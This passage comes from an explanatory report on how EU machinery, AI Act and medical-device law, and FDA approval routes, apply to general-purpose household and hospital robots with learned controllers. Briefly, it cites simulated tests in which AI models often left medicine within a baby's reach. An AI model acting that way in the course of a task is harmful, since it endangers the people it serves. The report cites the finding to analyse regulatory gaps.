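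| Keeps a two-legged robot upright during a safety stop | Probably | Notified body | Maker, unless the software goes on learning |
| Lowers a person into the chair after a fault | Yes | Notified body | Maker, unless the software goes on learning |
| Refuses to put medicine beside a baby | Yes, if the maker relies on it to reduce the risk | Notified body | Maker, unless the software goes on learning |

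Balancing is a borderline case because a robot also balances during ordinary chores. The regulation lets a machine stop with its motors powered when its operation requires this, but the machine must then monitor and maintain the stop. If learned software maintains the stop, the maker can hardly argue that the software has no protective role.

It is difficult to keep learned software out of the chair skill's safety functions. A conventional monitor can limit how hard the robot pulls, but if a sensor fails halfway through the movement, the robot still has to lower the person safely. The maker can either write the software for this by hand, which is difficult, or let the learned controller do it and accept that the controller performs a safety function.

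Whether a robot's refusal of a dangerous request counts as a safety function depends on the maker's own risk assessment. If the assessment identifies medicine near a baby as a hazard and relies on the controller to refuse requests that would create it, the refusal is a safety function. If the maker called the refusal an ordinary feature instead, the hazard would have no protective measure, and a line in the manual would not be an adequate substitute. Makers who assess the risks honestly may therefore need a notified body more often than they expect. But when a maker assesses its own robot, no outsider checks before sale whether the assessment is honest.

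### Is the exemption sound engineering or a gap?

Many safety engineers would welcome a rule that encourages makers to keep learned software out of safety functions. According to UNM, an ISO technical report on machine learning in machinery calls for a safeguard independent of the AI wherever its results could increase a risk. In *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, published in the German accident insurers' magazine, Beckers (2025) says that classical methods cannot provide a rigorous safety proof for AI. He recommends using AI for assistance functions, which add to the existing safety functions but do not count towards the required risk reduction.

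A notified body would have no easier way to prove that a learned controller is safe. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), no harmonised standards for AI existed under the regulation as of August 2026. Compulsory assessment of every learned controller could therefore produce certificates with little evidence behind them. An engineer can, however, verify a conventional monitor.

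Critics can reply that a monitor would not stop the robot from leaving medicine within a baby's reach, as AI models often did in Chang and colleagues' simulated tests. If the maker does not classify the controller's judgement as a safety function, no outsider has to examine it before sale.

The exemption also gives makers a reason not to call their software a safety function. UNM treats the system that drops the saw's blade as a safety function, while the German institute that worked on the saw calls it an assistance system. The camera, the software and the danger are the same, but only UNM's label could lead to assessment by a notified body. A robot maker could install a learned person detector as "assistance" and avoid outside assessment, even though owners would soon rely on it as much as on a certified one.

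The exemption looks odd next to the rule for chainsaws. A chainsaw maker that departs from the harmonised standards needs a notified body, but the maker of a robot that helps frail people to stand may not need one if the robot has no learned safety function. Public authorities can still intervene after sale, and may demand the source code if they need it to check compliance. The power to demand source code may be of little use with a learned controller, because the regulation defines source code as something humans can understand, and such a controller consists largely of billions of numbers.

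The European Commission can add robots to Annex I if they prove dangerous, but it must consider accident data from at least the preceding four years, and little such data exists for household robots. Its current study focuses on accidents at work because it found that the European Injury Database was structured in a way that was incompatible with its other data. Injuries at home could therefore go unnoticed for some time. A 2026 amendment requires additional AI rules in Annex III by August 2028, but only for systems classed as high-risk under the AI Act.

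The engineering case is convincing for speed, force and distance, because the monitor provides the protection and can be verified, but it does not justify leaving the controller's other decisions without outside review. A notified body could check the maker's list of hazards and safety functions, since reviewing the whole controller every month would be impractical. It would look for hazards that are prevented only by the controller deciding correctly, and would repeat the review only when an update changed the list. The chair skill would trigger a new review, but better towel folding normally would not. The regulation does not currently require such reviews.

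### Can a general-purpose robot have a "defined task"?

The rule that a self-evolving machine must stay within its "defined task and movement space" suits a factory arm that welds one part inside a fence. For a household robot, the movement space is easier to limit than the task. The maker can limit the reach and height of the arms, and the owner can mark the stairs or a child's bedroom as off limits on a map. Conventional software can then enforce the boundary if the robot can determine its position.

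The task is harder to define. Recital 12 describes machines that work on "defined tasks" and can still learn new actions, so the legislators expected a machine to have several tasks and to improve at them. If the task were "whatever the owner asks", the rule would forbid nothing, and if it were a single job such as welding, no general-purpose robot could comply. As with intended use, the maker can define the example robot's task as the 40 chores it has trained and tested the robot to do. The robot may then learn a better way to fold shirts but must not teach itself to lift people.

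A list of chores still allows too much if the whole list applies at all times. Using a knife may be within the robot's task when it prepares vegetables but not when it folds towels. It would be safer to treat the current chore as the defined task and have the monitor apply different limits to each chore. The regulation does not clearly require this, but it has a similar requirement for machines with several operating modes that need different protective measures. These machines must have a selector that can be locked in each mode, or another method that restricts certain functions to certain operators.

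The chair skill fits that description well, because it requires the firm contact that the robot must avoid during chores. On the ward, the maker could restrict the chair mode to trained nurses, who would switch it on for a particular patient. At home, the person who needs help may be alone, so the maker would have to let her switch it on herself but keep a visiting grandchild from doing so.

These limits apply only to the robot, so its maker can still add new tasks in an update. Whether that requires a new conformity assessment depends on the rules for substantial modification. If "self-evolving" is read narrowly, the defined-task rule does not cover a frozen controller, but the mode selector requirement and the general ban on hazardous behaviour still apply.

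## Which robots count as high-risk under the EU AI Act

The Machinery Regulation contains very little about how a maker should train a learned controller or choose its training data. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers both, but only for AI systems that count as high-risk. Since July 2026 its high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, although they will still apply to many medical devices. The example robot may therefore be exempt from these rules as a household helper but have to meet them once its maker sells it for helping disabled people to stand.

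### A safety component in a product that needs outside assessment

Some AI systems are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications. For robots, the usual route is Article 6(1), which covers AI in regulated products. An AI system is high-risk under this article only if it meets both conditions:

1. It is a safety component of a product that falls under one of the EU product laws in Annex I of the AI Act, or it is itself such a product.
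2. That law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product.

The AI Act's definition of a safety component is wider than the one in machinery law. It includes components meant to prevent or reduce risks, and also any component whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that times a lift's doors, which may be meant for efficiency but could injure someone if it failed. AI that saves fuel in a gas appliance is also a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating is not, because a fault would at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill.

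The example robot's learned controller meets the first condition because a mistake could scald a child, even though the controller's purpose is to do chores. The separate monitor reduces this danger by limiting speed and force, but does not remove it. The Commission's draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm, and Chang and colleagues' simulated tests suggest that the risk meets this standard.

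A maker has less control over this condition than over the equivalent question in machinery law, because calling a learned person detector "assistance" does not change what happens when it fails. Lawmakers narrowed the definition slightly in 2026, so AI that serves only convenience or automation no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception does not mention property, so software that could at worst break a plate probably now falls outside the definition, while a controller that handles knives is still covered.

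Most household robots will not meet the second condition. If hand-written software performs all the safety functions, machinery law does not require a notified body, so the AI controller is not high-risk, however dangerous its mistakes could be. The European Commission also expects most smart home appliances to fall outside the high-risk category, because a faulty washing machine or thermostat usually causes only inconvenience and its AI is therefore not a safety component.

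The robot's status under the AI Act can change if it uses learned software to detect people, because the Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". If the term is read broadly, it covers even a frozen detector, which no longer learns. The detector then needs assessment by a notified body, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. It is not high-risk on the narrow reading.

Even on the broad reading, it is unclear whether the learned controller would become high-risk along with the detector. Article 6(1) refers to a product that needs third-party assessment, and the robot is one product, so under the literal wording one learned safety function could make the whole controller high-risk. But machinery law requires that assessment only for the detector, and the Commission's view that the AI Act builds on the risk classes in product law supports limiting high-risk status to it.

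A maker cannot avoid high-risk status by choosing self-assessment. Some product laws allow self-assessment only if the maker follows harmonised standards, as machinery law does for certain devices that detect people. The Commission treats these products as meeting the second condition even if the maker assesses them without a notified body.

### What high-risk status requires

The main duties are in Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17. The examples in the table apply them to the robot's chair skill.

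| Article | Duty of the maker | Example for the chair skill |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Reassess the risk of falls as new evidence comes in |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | Include people of different weights and with different disabilities |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Describe the controller's design, training and test results |
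| 12 | Make the system log events automatically | Record when the robot starts to pull and when it lets go |
| 13 | Explain the system's abilities and limits | Tell the hospital which patients the robot must not help |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | Let a nurse interrupt the movement safely |
| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | State how often attempts fail, and test in poor light |
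| 17 | Run a quality management system | Set a procedure for testing and releasing each monthly update |

Article 10, which covers training data, adds the most to what machinery law already requires. A force test measures how hard the robot can pull, but it can't reveal that the training examples included hardly anyone with one weak leg. An examiner who reviews the data could find that gap before it affects a patient.

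Article 15 requires the maker to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it, but the Act sets no minimum level, such as an acceptable number of falls per 100,000 attempts. High-risk status gives an examiner better records, but it does not settle how much evidence a learned controller needs.

### How machinery left the direct reach of the Act

Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A, and the maker shows compliance as part of the product's normal conformity assessment. Almost none of the Act applies to products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft. The EU instead takes the Act's requirements into account in the rules for each sector.

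The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. Article 6(1) still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk, but those systems are no longer subject to the duties in the table. Only a few other provisions still apply, including a new one that lets member states allow tests of these systems in real-world conditions.

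The Commission must now write the duties into the safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. The new requirements must reflect Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the AI Act, as well as its rules on keeping logs, monitoring and incident reports, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

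To be sure of meeting the August 2028 date, the Commission would have to adopt the delegated act by the beginning of April, because Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that period by another two. Makers would also need time to adapt before the rules apply. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reports that the Commission had started work by August 2026, but no draft appears to be public yet.

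If the Commission misses the deadline, the AI Act's own duties will not return, because machinery will still be in Section B. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. This accurately describes what the law requires the Commission to do, but the relocated requirements do not yet exist.

The list of what the delegated acts must reflect also omits duties in Articles 25 and 26. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs. Omitting it makes some sense, since the Machinery Regulation mainly covers makers and sellers rather than users. The omission of Article 25 matters more for robots. It requires a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access the system's maker will receive.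 A robot maker that buys its controller's underlying model from another company may need that information to assess the hazards.

### The same robot as a medical device

Medical devices stayed in Section A. From 2 August 2028, an AI system that is a safety component of a medical device must meet the high-risk duties directly if the device needs assessment by a notified body. Designs already on the market are exempt until their makers change them significantly. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk system.

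Whether the example robot counts as high-risk depends on its risk class under medical device law. Makers can assess most devices in the lowest class themselves, and patient hoists are usually in that class. If the chair skill were also in the lowest class, its controller would not meet the second condition of Article 6(1), as with the household robot. If it were in a higher class, a notified body would have to assess it, and the AI Act's high-risk duties would apply.

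The table compares four versions of the robot. It assumes that the delegated acts are in place on time.

| Version of the robot | Is its learned software high-risk? | AI duties from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Household robot with a hand-written monitor | No | No high-risk duties |
| Household robot with a frozen, learned person detector | Yes on the broad reading of "self-evolving", no on the narrow one | If high-risk, the new requirements in the Machinery Regulation |
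| Robot sold to help disabled people stand, in a class that needs a notified body | Yes | The AI Act's duties directly |
| Robot sold to help disabled people stand, in a class the maker may assess itself | No under medical device law | No high-risk duties from that law |

In the third row, the hospital also has duties under Article 26, such as assigning trained staff to oversee the robot. The Act exempts private owners from these duties if they use the robot for personal, non-professional purposes. The maker would not have to document the training data for an identical robot that it sells only for chores.

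A maker that uses one controller for both markets has to prepare the records for the hospital version, and home users benefit from that work too. But the duties also give the maker a reason to describe the chair skill as a convenience in the household version and make a medical claim only for the robots it sells to hospitals.

A robot that helps disabled people to stand is both a medical device and machinery, so it falls under laws in both sections of Annex I. Read literally, the exemption for Section B could release the maker from the AI duties that come with Section A. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this, since they chose to keep medical devices in Section A, and the maker of a medical robot would then have fewer AI duties than the maker of diagnostic software only because the robot is also machinery.

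The position of medical devices could still change. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving them to Section B as part of a wider reform of medical device law. The proposal would have required the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when adopting further rules for medical devices. The machinery amendment is firmer because it sets a deadline and requires a consistent level of protection.

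Parliament and the Council rejected the move for medical devices in their agreement of 7 May 2026 on the AI omnibus, according to *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, an analysis by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz. Parliament and the Council do not appear to have reached a decision on the rest of the December proposal, which is a separate bill.

As a compromise, the European Parliament and Council gave the Commission power to limit individual AI duties where a law in Section A already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the delegated acts setting these limits by 2 August 2027. For instance, it might limit Article 9, on risk management, because medical device law already requires risk management. Limiting Article 10, on training data, would be harder to justify unless medical device law had similarly detailed rules.

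### Radio links, toys and emotion recognition

The EU's Radio Equipment Directive might seem to bring household robots back under the AI Act. The directive is still in Section A, and almost every household robot has a wireless connection. If a robot counted as a household appliance outside the Machinery Regulation, the directive would also govern its basic safety.

Radio law almost never makes a robot high-risk. A maker may assess the safety of its radio equipment itself, even if it doesn't follow harmonised standards. If it departs from the standards, a notified body may have to assess the equipment's use of the radio spectrum. Since July 2026, however, an assessment required only for risks other than health and safety does not count towards Article 6(1).

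The directive's cybersecurity rules are harder to classify. They protect networks, personal data and payments rather than health or safety in the ordinary sense. But a hacker who took control of a 30 kg robot could hurt someone, so a regulator could argue that a cybersecurity assessment also concerns physical safety. That argument is weak as long as the legal requirement itself concerns only networks, data and fraud.

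Some robots are more likely to count as high-risk through toy law, which covers products intended, even if not exclusively, for children under 14 to play with. The example robot does not become a toy when a child chases it around the kitchen, because its maker never intended it for play. It might become one if an update added a game of catch and the maker advertised it to families. AI safety components in toys are high-risk if toy law requires third-party assessment, and the maker cannot avoid that classification by assessing the toy in-house using harmonised standards. A sensible maker would leave out the game, since it would be hard to make a heavy machine with powered arms meet the other requirements for toys.

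An update could also make part of the robot high-risk without changing its physical abilities. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to recognise emotions from a person's face, voice or other biometric data. If the robot learned to judge from such data whether its owner is sad and offer to call a friend, this function would be high-risk from 2 December 2027, eight months before the rules for AI in products apply. The exemption for machinery would not apply, because it covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). Detecting pain or tiredness would not count as emotion recognition, because the Act does not treat physical states as emotions.

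A home robot that comments on its owner's mood could face stricter AI rules than one that carries boiling water past her, because the list of high-risk uses is meant to protect privacy and other fundamental rights as well as safety. A robot's high-risk label is therefore a poor guide to how likely the robot is to injure someone.

### Is a robot foundation model a general-purpose AI model?

Robot makers often start from a foundation model, which a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to particular products. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Their developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties apply whether or not a robot that uses the model is high-risk.

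The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that can fold shirts, wipe tables and open doors arguably fits, though these could also count as variations of a single task, moving objects.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a more concrete test, though it is only indicative. A model is normally general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ computing operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes:

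6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

That is just below the threshold, and many newer models are well above it.

The second part of the test fits robots less well. A model that outputs only arm movements does not generate language and would probably fall outside the rules, however many chores it can do. A vision-language-action model built on a language model could qualify if it can still write text, even though the two models might control the same robot equally well.

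A robot maker that adapts someone else's general-purpose model does not usually become responsible for the whole model. Under the same guidelines, it becomes a provider of a general-purpose model if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. Adapting a large model with a few thousand hours of data on household chores would normally use far less.

For household robots, the main benefit of general-purpose status would be that the maker could learn from the supplier what the model can do and where it is unreliable. This would partly make up for Article 25 not applying. The rules would not require anyone to test whether a robot that uses the model drops a patient. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations face additional duties on systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public or the economy, but these duties are also a poor substitute for testing the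 robot in a home.

### Was moving machinery a mistake?

The European Parliament and Council justified the move by arguing that the two laws "might lead to overlaps". EUROGIP gives the example of a machine with an AI system that detects people. The maker might have had to assess the AI system under one law and then the complete machine under the other.

This reason is weaker than it looks, because the AI Act already made its requirements part of the product's normal conformity assessment and let makers include AI risks in their existing risk management and quality systems. In May 2026, the same month lawmakers agreed on the change, the European Commission wrote in its draft guidelines that these mechanisms avoided "any possible duplication". *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from Germany's commission for occupational safety and standards (KAN), reports that the machinery amendment came at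 short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

The shortage of qualified assessors is a better argument for moving the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Under the AI Act, notified bodies for products in Section A must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo points out in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that few bodies can carry out assessments under all the relevant laws. With the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation, a machinery body needs to qualify under only one law, although it still has to find people who understand machine learning.

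Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that the change leaves safeguards for workers uncertain. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the software was at fault. They say nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will transfer the AI Act's requirements, and they attribute the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

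Ståhl and Romani are right about the uncertainty, but the move has not yet removed any protection that was in force. The high-risk duties for AI in products were due to apply in August 2027, and the same amendment postponed them to August 2028 for every product still in Section A. Until then, medical devices don't have to meet them either. Ståhl and Romani also go too far when they write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. It requires some self-evolving machines to record data on their safety decisions, which could cover the forklift's brakes if "self-evolving" is read broadly. However, it has no comparable rules on training data or bias, so the record might show that the system missed the colleague but not why.

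Their point about standards is stronger. Until the EU has AI standards for machinery, makers may follow those written for the AI Act and benefit from a presumption of conformity. But standards only help makers meet legal requirements, and the AI requirements for machinery are still to come. The European standards bodies also missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, by October 2026, according to that month's update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

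Raposo, by contrast, considers the AI Act too demanding and argues that the omnibus only postponed the problem, since a company that could not comply for lack of a standard may still lack one when the new deadline arrives. This fairly describes the postponed dates, but not the machinery amendment, which she does not discuss and which changed where the rules will come from. Her argument that a standard meant for every sector may work in one and be nearly meaningless in another even supports that amendment. Requirements for machinery can deal directly with robots that move and lift.

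The main gap for household robots existed before the omnibus, and neither criticism addresses it. A robot with a hand-written monitor was never high-risk, because machinery law did not require a notified body for it. The delegated acts cannot change this, since they may add requirements only for AI systems that Article 6(1) already classes as high-risk. Even if the AI Act's duties were transferred in full and on time, the training data behind most household robots would still get no outside review. To require that review, the EU would have to put such robots on the Machinery Regulation's list of products that need a notified body, or drop the second condition of Article 6(1) for robots that share a home with people.

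## Medical device approval for robots in hospitals

Machinery law deals only with safety, but medical device law also requires evidence that a product benefits patients. The maker of the example robot therefore needs this additional evidence once it markets the chair skill as a way to help disabled people stand. How closely an outsider checks the evidence depends on the robot's risk class in Europe and on the approval route in the United States.

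### Risk classes in Europe

The MDR has four risk classes, from I (lowest) to III. Makers assess most class I devices themselves, while every device in the higher classes needs a notified body. Its Annex VIII contains 22 rules for choosing the class. Several of them apply to "active" devices, which run on electricity or another outside source of energy. The table applies these rules to things a hospital robot might do.

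| Function the maker claims | Rule | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Moving or steadying a patient, like a hoist | 13 | I |
| Exercising weak legs as a treatment | 9 | IIa, or IIb if the energy applied could be hazardous |
| Putting medicine into a patient's mouth | 12 | IIa, or IIb if the way it does so could be hazardous |
| Monitoring breathing or heart rate | 10 and 11 | IIa, or IIb if a change could mean immediate danger |
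| Diagnosing a patient and adjusting its own treatment to match | 22 | III |

The chair skill could fall under either of the first two rows. Rule 9 covers therapeutic devices that exchange energy with the body, and a robot that pulls someone to her feet exchanges energy with her. A hoist also does this, but hoists are usually in class I. A hoist that raises a 70 kg patient by 30 cm does about 206 joules of work on her, twice as much as a robot that takes half her weight. Therapeutic purpose is a better distinction than energy, because a hoist moves patients without treating them. If the maker sells the chair skill as a way to get from the chair to the bathroom, class I is defensible. If the maker advertises stronger legs after six weeks of practice, the robot is probably in class IIa and needs a notified body.

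That result is troubling because the patient can fall just as hard in either case. Classification depends mainly on the kind of medical action, so a powered machine that only moves people comes under Rule 13, which covers all active devices not covered by the other rules.

When several rules apply to one device, the strictest one determines its class. Adding a function that monitors breathing could therefore move the whole robot from class I to class IIb. This gives makers of general-purpose robots a reason to leave such functions out or to sell them as separate software on another device.

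### Clinical evaluation and the notified body

Every medical device in Europe, even in class I, needs a clinical evaluation showing that the device's benefits outweigh its risks. The data may come from the maker's own clinical investigation (a study on patients), published studies of an equivalent device, or experience after sale.

Two devices are equivalent only if their technical, biological and clinical characteristics are so similar that there would be no clinically significant difference in safety or performance. The technical comparison explicitly includes software algorithms. A hoist and the example robot may serve the same patients, but a nurse controls the hoist with a button and a learned controller moves the robot, so the robot's maker could hardly rely on studies of hoists. The MDR requires a clinical investigation only for implants and class III devices, with some exceptions.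 In other classes the maker can argue that laboratory tests are enough, though that would be hard to argue for a machine that holds a patient's weight.

Suppose the maker runs a study in which the robot lifts each of 100 patients ten times a day for five days and drops nobody. The rule of three, applied to these 5,000 lifts as it was to failure-free hours, gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 3/5,000, or one drop in about 1,700 lifts. The hospital's ten robots would do 300 lifts a day between them, so at that rate they would drop a patient every five or six days. The real uncertainty is larger because 50 lifts of the same patient are not independent tests.

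A study of this size is therefore poor evidence about rare accidents, but unlike any bench test, it can show whether patients get out of their chairs more often, whether confused patients grab the wrong arm, and whether nurses come to trust the robot with people it should not help.

For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body audits the maker's quality management system and reviews technical documentation, including the clinical evaluation. It reviews this documentation for every class III device, but may review only a representative sample of devices in class IIa and most of class IIb. It can restrict a certificate to certain groups of patients or require further studies after the device goes on sale. Both powers would be useful for the chair skill, since the notified body could first approve it for patients who can support half their own weight and extend the group later. The certificate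 lasts at most five years, and the notified body audits the maker at least once a year during that time.

Device makers had trouble finding notified bodies when the MDR took effect. EU states had designated 51 by October 2025, according to an official evaluation cited by MedTech Dive. That eases the general shortage, but few examiners probably have much experience with learned controllers for robots that touch patients.

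### Three routes in the United States

The FDA puts devices into three classes. Class I devices need to meet only general requirements, such as registration and reporting. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as a particular test. Class III is for devices whose risks neither set of requirements can adequately control, or about which too little is known.

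**510(k) clearance**, named after a section of the device statute, requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market. The new device must have the same intended use. It may use different technology, but only if the difference raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness and data show that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

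**De Novo classification** is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The FDA assesses the risks directly and, if it grants the request, creates a new device type with its own special controls. Makers of later devices of that type can then use the first one as their predicate.

**Premarket approval** is the strictest route and applies to class III devices. The maker must give the FDA scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is reasonably safe and effective, and can't rely on its similarity to a device already on the market.

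The example robot very likely doesn't qualify for the exemption that would let its maker avoid all three. Makers can normally sell battery-powered patient lifts, which are in class I, without a 510(k). This exemption ends when a device has a different intended use or works by a "different fundamental scientific technology" from others of its type. Existing lifts have slings, motors and buttons, while the example robot uses camera images to determine when to pull.

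The 510(k) route is hardly more promising. The patient lift might be a predicate for moving patients, but the robot's learned controller raises questions that the lift did not, such as whether the robot can detect that a patient has fainted. A surgical robot with machine learning might be closer in technology, but its purpose is surgery, and the maker is not allowed to combine the purpose of one predicate with the technology of another. Predicates are harder to find for robots that do more tasks, and no device on the market has an intended use that combines lifting patients, fetching medicine and folding towels.

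De Novo is therefore the natural route for the chair skill, and powered exoskeletons show how it could work. In 2014 the FDA granted a De Novo request for ReWalk, a motorised frame that people with paralysed legs wear to walk. The special controls for this new device type include clinical testing that accounts for how much supervision users need and the obstacles and terrain where they will walk. Later exoskeletons reached the market through 510(k). Similar controls for a robot that helps people stand could specify tests on low armchairs and wet floors, and every later maker would have to meet them.

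Clearing each robot by comparison with an earlier device, its predicate, may let small changes add up to a large one. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, discuss this "predicate creep", in which each device differs a little from its predicate until, several clearances later, a far more complex device is on sale. If the first approved robot helps people out of chairs, the second might turn patients in bed and the third carry them, each after a comparison with the one before. FDA reviewers can refuse a step that is too large, but they will find it harder to object to the total of many small ones.

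### The standards for medical robots

Whichever approval route a maker takes, it usually relies on the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60601 family of standards for medical electrical equipment. These standards are based on basic safety and essential performance. *Basic safety* means that the equipment does not hurt anyone directly, for example by an electric shock. *Essential performance* is a clinical function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. The equipment must normally maintain both when a single part fails.

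Essential performance is a suitable requirement for the chair skill because it would include holding the patient until she is securely standing or seated. A robot that cut its power and let go before then would fail the requirement, even though it had stopped moving.

Two particular standards from 2019 adapt these ideas to robots. IEC 80601-2-77 covers robotically assisted surgical equipment, where the hazards include an instrument moving unexpectedly inside the patient. IEC 80601-2-78 covers robots that physically interact with impaired patients to rehabilitate, assess, compensate for or alleviate movement problems. Exoskeletons and machines that train patients to walk are typical examples. This second standard also covers the example robot if its maker sells it to compensate for weak legs.

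IEC 80601-2-78 excludes personal care robots and refers readers to ISO 13482 for them, while the draft revision of ISO 13482 excludes medical robots. If a robot is both, its maker must work out for itself how the robot can switch safely from avoiding contact during chores to making contact deliberately for the chair skill.

### How autonomous are approved robots?

The technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 describes the autonomy of medical equipment through four functions, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists as generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. Several times a second during the chair skill, the example robot would monitor how the patient leans, generate possible responses such as pulling, waiting or lowering her, select one and execute it. The nurse would only start and interrupt the process.

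For surgical robots, researchers more often use a single scale. Lee and colleagues searched FDA databases for robots cleared from 2015 to 2023, screened 37,981 records, and identified 49 surgical robots, which they placed on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots | With clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 13 |
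| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 | 3 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Makes a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with minimal intervention | 0 | – |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without a human | 0 | – |

The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 robots through 510(k) and admitted five through De Novo. It regulated all of them as class II, following the precedent it set in 1993 when it cleared AESOP, the first surgical robot. At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews the robot's plan or action and decides whether it should go ahead. The FDA could accept these robots partly because a trained person remained responsible for each decision.

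A surgeon can study a plan for milling a bone before the robot touches the patient, but a nurse cannot approve each adjustment the robot makes while someone is rising from a chair. In this respect the example robot would be more autonomous than any robot in the table, although its task is much less invasive. Lee and colleagues warn that levels of autonomy are not a complete measure of risk, which also depends on the procedure.

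Researchers also disagree about how to assign the levels. *Surgery 4.0*, an article from August 2026, puts robots that mill bone at level 4, along with laser eye surgery and radiosurgery, because the machine carries out the programmed step while the surgeon only supervises. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot, TSolution One, at level 3. The classifications differ because *Surgery 4.0* considers who acts on the tissue, while the definition of level 4 in the table requires a whole procedure. Regulators would have to settle such cases before tying the amount of clinical evidence to the level.

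Only two of the robots that Lee and colleagues found had machine learning in their FDA submissions, and it was limited to jobs such as matching the patient's position to scans, moving the camera and taking measurements. Three more makers advertised machine learning that the FDA's summary documents did not mention. One of them, the maker of the hair transplant robot ARTAS, said that its machine learning "learns new patterns to deliver continuous improvement". The study did not establish whether the maker had exaggerated or the summary had left something out. Either way, a hospital cannot tell from the public record of the clearance whether the robot's behaviour can change.

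These figures end in 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. But in January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reported that there were no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on humans. The bone-milling robots seem to contradict this, unless "autonomous" means software that makes its own decisions during the operation rather than carrying out a plan.

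### What a hospital checks for itself

If the hospital buys its ten robots only to carry linen and supplies, they are not medical devices, and no outside body has to review their use on a ward. EU employers must assess the risks that work equipment poses to their staff and train staff to use it. Patients depend on the hospital's general duty of care, and the hospital has to write its own acceptance test.

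Infection control comes early because it can rule out a robot before anyone has tested its skills. Every surface that people touch has to withstand the hospital's disinfectants, and joints and wheels must not trap dirt. This conflicts with contact safety, since the soft covers that reduce the force of a collision are harder to clean than a hard shell. If wiping a robot's hands and waiting for the disinfectant to work takes three minutes, a robot that visits 40 rooms a day spends two hours on cleaning. The hospital can reduce this time by keeping robots out of patients' rooms, or only out of isolation rooms.

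Getting a robot through doors and into lifts takes cooperation from people who don't work for its maker. A robot can call a lift through a wireless link to the lift's controls, but the lift company has to install the link. It can also press the buttons with its hand, but this may fail when the lift is full. Staff should test what happens when the fire alarm sounds with a robot in the lift, and whether a robot with a flat battery can block a fire door or a bed on its way to surgery.

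Network checks cover privacy and signal loss as well as hacking. The robot's cameras record patients, and the maker may use remote operators, as 1X does for NEO. The hospital needs to know who can watch, where the images go and whether the maker uses them for training. IT staff usually put such equipment on a separate part of the network so that a hacked robot cannot reach patient records. They should also walk the robot's routes to find places without a signal and check that it stops safely there.

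Training has to reach night staff, cleaners and temporary nurses as well as the people who attended the launch. They need to know how to stop a robot, move it by hand and report a near miss, and which tasks it is not meant for. If the household version comes with the chair skill, a nurse on a busy shift will eventually use it on a patient. The safest acceptance check is to confirm that the maker has switched the skill off and that ward staff cannot switch it back on.

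Hospitals often finish their evaluation with a trial on one ward. If one robot makes 40 deliveries a day for 30 days without hitting anyone, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is 3/1,200, or one collision in 400 deliveries. Ten robots would make 400 deliveries a day, so the trial cannot rule out an average of one collision a day. It is much better at finding frequent local problems, such as a ramp that is too steep or a door that closes too fast.

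### The proposed reform of the MDR

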